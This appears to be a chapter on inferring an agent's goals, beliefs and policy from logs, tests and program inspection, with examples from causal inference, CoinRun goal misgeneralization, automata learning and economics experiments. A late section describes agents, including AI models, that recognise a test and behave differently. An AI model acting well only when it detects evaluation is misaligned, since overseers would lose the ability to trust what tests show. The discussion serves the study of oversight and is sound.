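If the worst-case advantage of one treatment were positive, the system would prefer that treatment under every world model that fits the data. Suppose we keep the two success rates the same but raise the probability of a blood pressure of 1 to q. The worst-case advantage is then 1.5q − 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5q − 1 for treatment 0.

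| Share with a blood pressure of 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.55 |

Once q is above two thirds, the observer can exclude treatment 0 and predict with certainty that the system will choose treatment 1.

The observer can exclude treatment 0 if q is greater than 1/(1 + s₁ − s₀). The two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so q must be above one half even if treatment 1 always works in these patients and treatment 0 never does. If the difference is only 0.1, q must be above about 0.91. If a blood pressure of 1 never occurs in the data, the worst case is −1 for both treatments, so the observer learns nothing.

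Collecting data on more patients of the same kind doesn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact values of q, s₁ and s₀, which we would have after observing infinitely many patients. None of those patients could show what the second drug would do to someone whose blood pressure is naturally 0.

Even if the observer learned the true effect, they could use it to predict the system's choice only if the system's beliefs were also accurate in the new situation. If the second drug makes treatment 1 better, a system that believes model B will still choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits become tighter if the system has learned the correct effects in several environments, such as some where researchers fixed part of what is about to change. Knowing something about the hidden factors can also narrow the range.

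### What happens when the assumptions are weaker

In the example, the system knew exactly what the second drug would do to blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system is told only that blood pressure will work differently in the new hospital, and not how, the worst case is −1 regardless of the data.

The system might at least learn how common each blood pressure is among the new patients. In another version of the example, doctors who have used the system mainly with young patients move it to an older population, where 90% have a blood pressure of 1, up from 40%. For patients with that blood pressure, the limits are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0, so the observer can exclude neither. In the table above, a share of 0.9 was enough to exclude treatment 0, but that was the share in the original data. A high share helps much less if the situation becomes common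 only later.

The system's beliefs about the original patients may also be slightly wrong. If its probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event), the limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Or the system may notice only large differences in utility. If it reliably rejects a treatment only when the other's utility is more than 0.1 higher, the threshold for q rises from 0.67 to 0.73.

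A slight difference between what the system wants and what the observer measures matters more. Suppose the system maximises its own idea of health, and we know only that when the medical test shows success, the system agrees at least 90% of the time. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82, and the observer could never exclude a treatment, however common a blood pressure of 1 was. Because the system might also regard every failure of treatment 0 as a success, the limit for treatment 1 is 0.9s₁q − 1, which is always negative.

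To narrow the prediction, the observer would also need to know how the system judges failures. If the system mistakes at most 10% of them for successes, the worst-case advantage of treatment 1 is 1.35q − 1, and the observer can exclude treatment 0 when q is above 0.74.

This method cannot determine some beliefs. One standard of fairness requires that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for a utility between 0 and 1, the system's belief about the difference in outcome can lie anywhere in a range of width 1, whatever the system has done. That range always includes zero, so behaviour alone cannot show that the system believes it is treating someone unfairly.

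### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment that shows what can happen when an agent's goal differs from the one its designers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run and jump through obstacle-filled levels of the video game CoinRun, and rewarded it for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

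During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" would have led to the same actions. An observer would have seen a skilled agent that collected coins. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so this wasn't a general breakdown in an unfamiliar environment.

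A longer record of the same training levels would not have distinguished between the two goals. Agents were much less likely to ignore the coin when the researchers put it in a random place in some of the training levels, and even a small share of such levels helped. The requirement that q be above one half applies when a situation arises naturally and hidden factors may be responsible for it, so it doesn't conflict with this result. When researchers place the coin at random, hidden factors can't explain its position, and the agent directly experiences what follows from each choice.

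The experiment shows that knowing the reward used in training isn't the same as knowing what the agent will pursue later, and Bellot and colleagues' main results require the latter. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents learn the wrong goal, because its designers chose a setting in which two goals were easy to confuse.

### Recovering a world model by setting goals

An observer who can give the agent new goals can learn much more about its beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem about agents that can pursue many goals almost as well as possible. An observer can reconstruct the transition probabilities of such an agent's environment from its choices.

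The trick is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we don't know how often action c in room 4 leads to room 5. We put a skilled agent in room 1 and give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take a now, and then have the first try of c in room 4 lead to room 5
- take b now, and then have the first n tries of c in room 4 all lead to room 1.

The true probability is 0.1, so the first bet succeeds with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9^n. When n is 21, the second is more likely to succeed (0.109), and the agent takes b. When n is 22, its probability falls to 0.098, and the agent takes a. An observer who knows nothing about the room can calculate from this switch alone that the true probability lies between 0.099 and 0.103.

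The original theorem used goals that combined very many alternatives, and its error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures the length of the goals. Cifuentes shows that goals that combine only two alternatives are enough for a deterministic agent, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

He also extends the theorem to agents that randomise, using the more complicated goals. These agents must achieve each goal with more than half of the highest possible probability. An agent that reached only half that probability could choose between the bets by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing about its environment. The observer also needs to know how likely the agent is to take each action first, which a single choice doesn't show.

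The result holds even for agents that can't see which room they are in. After the first action, such an agent can succeed by moving at random until it has made enough tries. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

The observer could also use this method to learn, without a map, where the agent thinks the actions in room 5 lead. But the method works only if the agent is good at a whole family of goals, and the number of goals in the family grows exponentially with their length. It recovers what the agent knows about the environment in which it is skilled, whereas the medical system's two world models differed only about a change that hadn't happened yet.

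Our six-room log shows one agent pursuing one unknown goal. The agent chose c in room 4 once, and it would have done so whether its favourite room was 3, 4 or 5, and whether it put the chance of reaching room 5 at 10% or 50%. A log could contain the answers to questions like those above only if someone had given the agent these goals while recording it.

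## Choosing further observations

An observer who wants to know what the agent does in room 5 can do more than study the existing log. There are four ways to learn more:

- wait until the agent enters room 5 by itself
- put the agent in room 5
- ask it what it would do there
- inspect the mechanism that produces its actions.

Waiting is slow because the agent enters room 5 only about once in 20 circuits. A deterministic memoryless agent that fits the log will never enter room 6. The other methods are faster, but each can measure something slightly different from what waiting would measure.

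### Testing where the candidates disagree

A new observation can rule out a policy only if the remaining candidates specify different actions for the observed state. All nine policies that fit the six-room log take action a in room 1, so another visit there removes none of them. In room 5 they are evenly divided among the three actions, so one visit leaves three policies, whatever the agent does. A visit to room 6 then leaves one.

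To choose a test, the observer works out what each candidate would do in each state available for testing, and picks the state where their predictions are most evenly divided. If a share p of the total weight is on candidates that take a particular action, the test supplies on average

−Σ p log₂ p bits

where the sum runs over the possible actions. With equal weights on the nine policies, this is 1.58 bits for room 5 and zero for room 1.

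The best test depends on which candidate policies the observer considers plausible. Suppose only the odd-room rule and the upper-room rule remain, with weights of 80% and 20%. Both take c in room 6, so a visit there would not help distinguish them. In room 5, one takes a and the other takes c, so a visit would show which rule is correct. That visit would provide only 0.72 bits on average, because the observer already considers one outcome much more likely.

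The formula doesn't account for how much the answer matters. With the nine policies, rooms 5 and 6 are equally informative, but only the result for room 5 helps predict what the agent will do if nobody interferes. Also, one visit to a room determines the policy's entry for that room only if the agent is deterministic.

### A four-move test for the five strategies

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only a defection by the other player can distinguish the five two-state strategies that fit the log. Suppose the other player defects in round 6, cooperates in round 7, and defects in rounds 8 and 9. The player responds to each move one round later.

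| Strategy | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | D | C | D | D |
| Grim trigger | D | D | D | D |
| One-round punishment | D | C | D | C |
| Resumes after a further defection | D | D | C | D |

All five rows differ, so the test identifies the strategy. As Engle-Warnick and colleagues point out, the machines for grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ only in what they do when the other player cooperates after a defection, so the cooperative move in round 7 separates them. No series of three moves would distinguish all five strategies, but the observer can often stop early, because always cooperate can be identified in round 7, and grim trigger and the last strategy in round 9. If all five are equally likely, the observer needs three moves on average.

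The test can reduce later payoffs, however, so a diplomat might choose not to run it. If the player uses grim trigger, it will never cooperate again after the test. With the payoffs that Engle-Warnick and colleagues used, this would lower the other player's payoff by 30 in every later round.

The result is also conclusive only if the player has at most two memory states. A player with three could follow tit-for-tat until the other player defects twice in a row, and then defect forever. This test would not distinguish it from tit-for-tat, because the two consecutive defections come at the end. The observer could detect this player by adding one cooperative move to the test, but by Moore's theorem some player with more states would pass the longer test too.

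### How many tests are enough?

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, imagine a teacher who knows a rule and shows a learner examples of it. The learner may adopt any rule in a given class that fits the examples, so the teacher has to choose examples that rule out all the others. The teaching dimension of the class is the smallest number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest rule in it. Their rules have only two answers, but the definition also works for an agent with three actions.

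If any deterministic memoryless policy is possible, the teaching dimension is the number of states. Showing the agent's action in every state identifies the policy, but if the teacher leaves out one state, some other policy agrees with every example and differs only there. An observer therefore needs to see the agent act in all six rooms, and the log covers four.

Far fewer examples can be enough when the policy belongs to a restricted class. Suppose a building has 600 rooms in a row, and the agent takes action a in every room up to some point and action b in every room after it. A teacher needs two examples, the last room with a and the first room with b. Zhu (2012) uses threshold rules like this one to compare teaching with other ways of learning in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*.

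| How the rooms are chosen | Visits needed to find the exact point |
|---|---|
| By a teacher who knows the answer | 2 |
| By an observer who halves the range each time | at most 10 |
| At random, with repeats | 900 on average |

An observer, unlike a teacher, doesn't know the rule in advance, so the teaching dimension is a lower limit on how many tests the observer may need. Suppose a car has 20 sensors, with about a million possible combinations of readings, and brakes only when three particular sensors are all on. A teacher needs four examples: one with only those three sensors on, and three more, each with a different one of those three off. An observer who knows only that the car brakes when some fixed set of sensors is on can find the set in 20 tests, by switching off one sensor at a time while leaving the rest on.

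Ruling out exceptions is much harder, and it is often what an observer wants to do. Suppose an agent takes action a in all 600 rooms, or in all but one, where it takes b. A teacher can teach a rule with an exception by showing that one room, but has to show all 600 to teach "always a". Goldman and Kearns use a class of this kind to show that a single rule can cause a large teaching dimension. Removing "always a" from this class would reduce its teaching dimension from 600 to 1.

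An agent's rule can have a short description and still take many tests to identify. Servedio (2001) showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the number of examples needed to teach fairly short formulas that combine yes-or-no conditions without "not" can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

Finding the shortest list of examples is NP-hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the set-cover problem, which is to cover a collection of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong rules, and each example covers the rules that it eliminates. Repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules produces a list that is longer than the shortest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

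### Learning a machine in a single run

Each test of an agent with memory can change its memory state, so the next test starts in whatever state the last one left. Resetting the agent after every test would prevent this, but some agents, such as a rival government, can't be reset.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, replaced the reset with a homing sequence. This is a series of inputs that lets the observer work out, from the machine's outputs, which memory state the machine ends in.

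For example, suppose a player cycles through memory states 1, 2 and 3 in order, whatever the other player does. It cooperates in states 1 and 2 and defects in state 3. An observer who sees one cooperation can't tell whether the player is in state 1 or 2, but seeing two actions in a row is enough to tell.

| Two actions in a row | Memory state at the end |
|---|---|
| C, C | 2 |
| C, D | 3 |
| D, C | 1 |

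Any single move by the other player is a homing sequence for this machine, because the observer sees the machine's action before and after it. The move reveals the machine's current state but, unlike a reset, doesn't return it to a fixed one.

Schapire (1991) explains how to learn an unknown machine this way in *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms*. We can describe the method in terms of notebooks.

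1. Feed the homing sequence to the machine and record the outputs.
2. Open the notebook for those outputs, or start a new one. The same outputs always mean the same memory state, so all the experiments in a notebook begin from one state.
3. Carry out the next experiment that this notebook needs and record the result.
4. Repeat until one notebook contains enough results to build a correct model.

A machine with n memory states can respond to a homing sequence in at most n ways, so the observer needs at most n notebooks.

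At first, the observer doesn't know a homing sequence and starts with an empty one. Later, the same experiment in the same notebook may give two different results. The machine must then have been in two different states, so the sequence wasn't a homing sequence. The observer adds that experiment to the end of the sequence, throws away the notebooks and begins again. The observer has to do this at most n − 1 times.

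The experiments come from an earlier method by Dana Angluin, which assumes that the learner can reset the machine. Both her method and Rivest and Schapire's need a teacher. When the learner proposes a model, the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which is a series of inputs for which the model's predictions are wrong. With this help, Rivest and Schapire's method has a high probability of finding a correct model in time polynomial in the size of the machine and the length of the longest counterexample.

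Ron and Rubinfeld (1997) explain in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* why experiments alone can't always replace the teacher. Some machines work like combination locks. For example, a player could cooperate in every round unless the other player made one particular series of 20 moves. Such a player would need only about 20 memory states, but there are more than a million possible series, and trying a wrong one wouldn't help to find the right one.

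Schapire suggests that a robot could do without a teacher by using its model until a prediction fails, since the failure would be the counterexample. But if the machine is a combination lock, the model may predict correctly for years before a prediction fails.

Ron and Rubinfeld replace the teacher with the assumption that the learner knows an upper limit on the machine's cover time. The cover time is the number of random inputs after which, from any starting state, the machine has at least a 50% chance of having visited every state. Given this limit, the learner can find a correct model from a single run. The learner has to be given the limit because it has no efficient way to tell a combination lock from a machine with one state. Limits on the number of memory states, discussed earlier, have the same problem.

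All these methods also assume that the machine can get from any state to any other. As Schapire notes, if it can't, a learner that can't reset the machine will end up in a set of states it can't leave, and will learn only about those states. Grim trigger, for example, never returns to its cooperative state once the other player has defected.

### When it helps to ask an expert

A learner that imitates an expert can choose its observations by acting for itself and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches, as in the well-known method DAGGER. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, asking the expert is no better than having a log. Their proof uses an environment in which one wrong action leads to a state that the learner can never leave.

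Asking the expert can help if mistakes are recoverable. Let μ be the most total reward a learner can lose by taking one wrong action and then following the expert's policy for the rest of the run. The learner's expected loss is then at most μ times its expected number of wrong actions. If it makes a mistake with probability ε at each of H steps, this bound is μεH. If mistakes are not recoverable, errors can compound, and the loss can be of order εH².

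Suppose a learner drives a car for 50 steps and gets a reward of 1 for each step on the road. At each step on the road, it has a 0.001 probability of turning into a field by mistake. If the expert were in the field, it would drive straight back and lose a total reward of 2, so μ is 2. But the expert never leaves the road, so a log of its driving doesn't show how to get back. If a learner with only this log stays in the field until the end of the run, its expected loss is about 1.25. If it has also asked the expert what to do in the field, its expected loss is at most 50 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.1.

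Both learners make their first mistake equally often, but the second also gets the expert's answers in states the expert would never have visited. In the worst-case environment, μ is about as large as H, and the two limits are the same.

### Asking for a complete plan

Economists often ask people in experiments what they would do in every situation that could arise. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) traces this approach to Reinhard Selten, who introduced it in 1967. His subjects first played the game in the ordinary way until they understood it. They then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later experiments use a simpler version, called the strategy method, in which subjects state their response to each possible move by the other player.

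The method can fill in entries that ordinary play leaves empty. In one experiment that Brandts and Charness describe, a first player could end the game or pass the decision to a second player. Only five of the 66 first players passed it on, but the researchers had asked all the second players for their decisions in advance, so they had 66 observations instead of five.

Brandts and Charness reviewed 29 comparisons between what people said they would do and what they did in direct play. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results.

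This tally is encouraging, but it doesn't show that we can trust an individual's plan. Many of the studies compared one group's plans with another group's actions, and two groups can have the same average even if many people would depart from their own plans. In a market-entry game, for example, the number of people entering was about the same under both methods, but individuals behaved differently. Several studies did compare the same people's plans and choices.

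| Task | How often the plan and the choice differed |
|---|---|
| Insuring money against loss | 2 of 63 people |
| Accepting or rejecting an offer | 5.9% of decisions |
| Deciding when to sell an item | 8.2% of decisions |
| Returning money to a partner | 12 of 80 people |
| Cooperating with the next player, without advice | 3 of 31 choices |
| Cooperating with the next player, after advice to use grim trigger | 8 of 30 choices |

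People usually did what they had planned. But the experiments may have caused some of this consistency, since people who have just stated a plan may not like to change their minds.

The differences are larger for punishment. In one experiment, a player could send a misleading message about what they intended to do and then choose an action that hurt the other player. 28% of people chose to punish this when they decided in advance, compared with 56% when they decided after it had happened. In another experiment, nobody planned to punish a selfish choice, but 42% of those who faced one did. Brandts and Charness found five studies that allowed this comparison, and in all of them punishment was more common when people decided after the event.

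People can also plan to be harsher than they are. In the experiment where players received advice to use grim trigger, those who departed from their plans had typically adopted that strategy and then cooperated when it required them to defect. We therefore can't correct stated plans just by assuming that people will punish more than they say.

The observer of the repeated prisoner's dilemma wants to know how the player would respond to a defection, and stated plans seem to be least reliable for this kind of response.

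One possible explanation is that imagining an insult doesn't make people as angry as receiving one, although Brandts and Charness found no clear evidence that emotional situations in general produce larger differences. The method may also change the decision itself. In these experiments a stated plan is often binding, so a subject decides what to commit to before knowing whether the situation will arise. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I* argues that the two methods are strategically equivalent if the payoffs from stating a plan are those of the original game multiplied by one constant and added to another. This condition concerns incentives, so people could still feel differently about the two decisions.

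Outside the laboratory, plans are usually not binding, and the agent may have reasons to misstate them. A government that wants to deter an attack will say it would retaliate, whether or not it would.

### When the agent recognises the test

Putting the agent in a state seems more reliable than asking about it, but the agent may be able to tell that someone put it there and act differently. The robot with the safety routines, for example, takes b if someone carries it into room 6 but c if it gets there through a motor fault. An observer who carries it in to find out what it would do after a fault will record "room 6: b", which is correct for being carried in but wrong for a fault.

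The same problem arises with any agent that can distinguish a test from the real situation. If a player knows that the defection in round 6 is part of an experiment, it may not retaliate, even though it would against a genuine defection. If an AI model can tell an invented scenario from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the scenario doesn't show that it would behave well in ordinary use.

Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because the agent can recognise the test every time. Testing the agent in a state where its natural behaviour is already known is more useful. The robot takes a whenever it drives into room 1. If the observer carries it into room 1 and it takes b, being carried affects what it does. If it takes a, that is reassuring, but it might still respond to being carried into another room.

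The observer can also try to make the test indistinguishable from the real situation. Brandts and Charness mention that an experimenter could falsely tell a subject that the other player had made an unusual choice, but experimental economists don't accept this kind of deception.

A better approach is often to change something earlier in the run and let the agent reach the state by itself. In the six rooms, the observer could make action c in room 4 lead to room 5 half the time instead of one time in ten. The agent would then enter room 5 about once every four circuits, arriving in the usual way. This works as long as the agent doesn't notice the change or respond to how often it visits the room.

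### Reading the agent's program

If the agent is a machine, the observer may be able to read its program or run a copy, which can settle questions that no log can. If the program is a table of six actions, the observer can read the entries for rooms 5 and 6. For a player with two memory states, the observer needs to read only two actions and four transitions to know what it would do after every possible history. The observer could also learn the limit on memory states from the program, which can't be inferred from behaviour.

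With a copy of the agent, the observer can save its memory at any point, try one series of inputs, restore the memory and try another, as many times as necessary. The observer can therefore test grim trigger's response to a defection without ending cooperation in the real game.

Reading the program can also reveal a combination lock that the observer would never find by testing. The transition rule may contain the right series of moves. But a programmer can store the combination in a scrambled form, so that the program can check whether a series is right without containing the series itself. Someone who reads such a program may learn that the player will defect after some series of moves, but have no practical way to find out which.

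Even a program with nothing hidden in it can be hard to analyse. The observer can run it on any input, but may want to know whether any input at all would make it take a certain action. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no method can answer this for every program if memory is unlimited. If memory is limited, the observer could in principle check every memory state, but even a device with one kilobyte has far too many to check.

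A program also describes only what the agent does with an input. To predict what a robot will do in room 5, we need to know what input it will get from its sensors there and whether its motors will carry out the action it selects. If the robot learns from experience, we also need to know what will happen to it before it gets there, because that may change its table.
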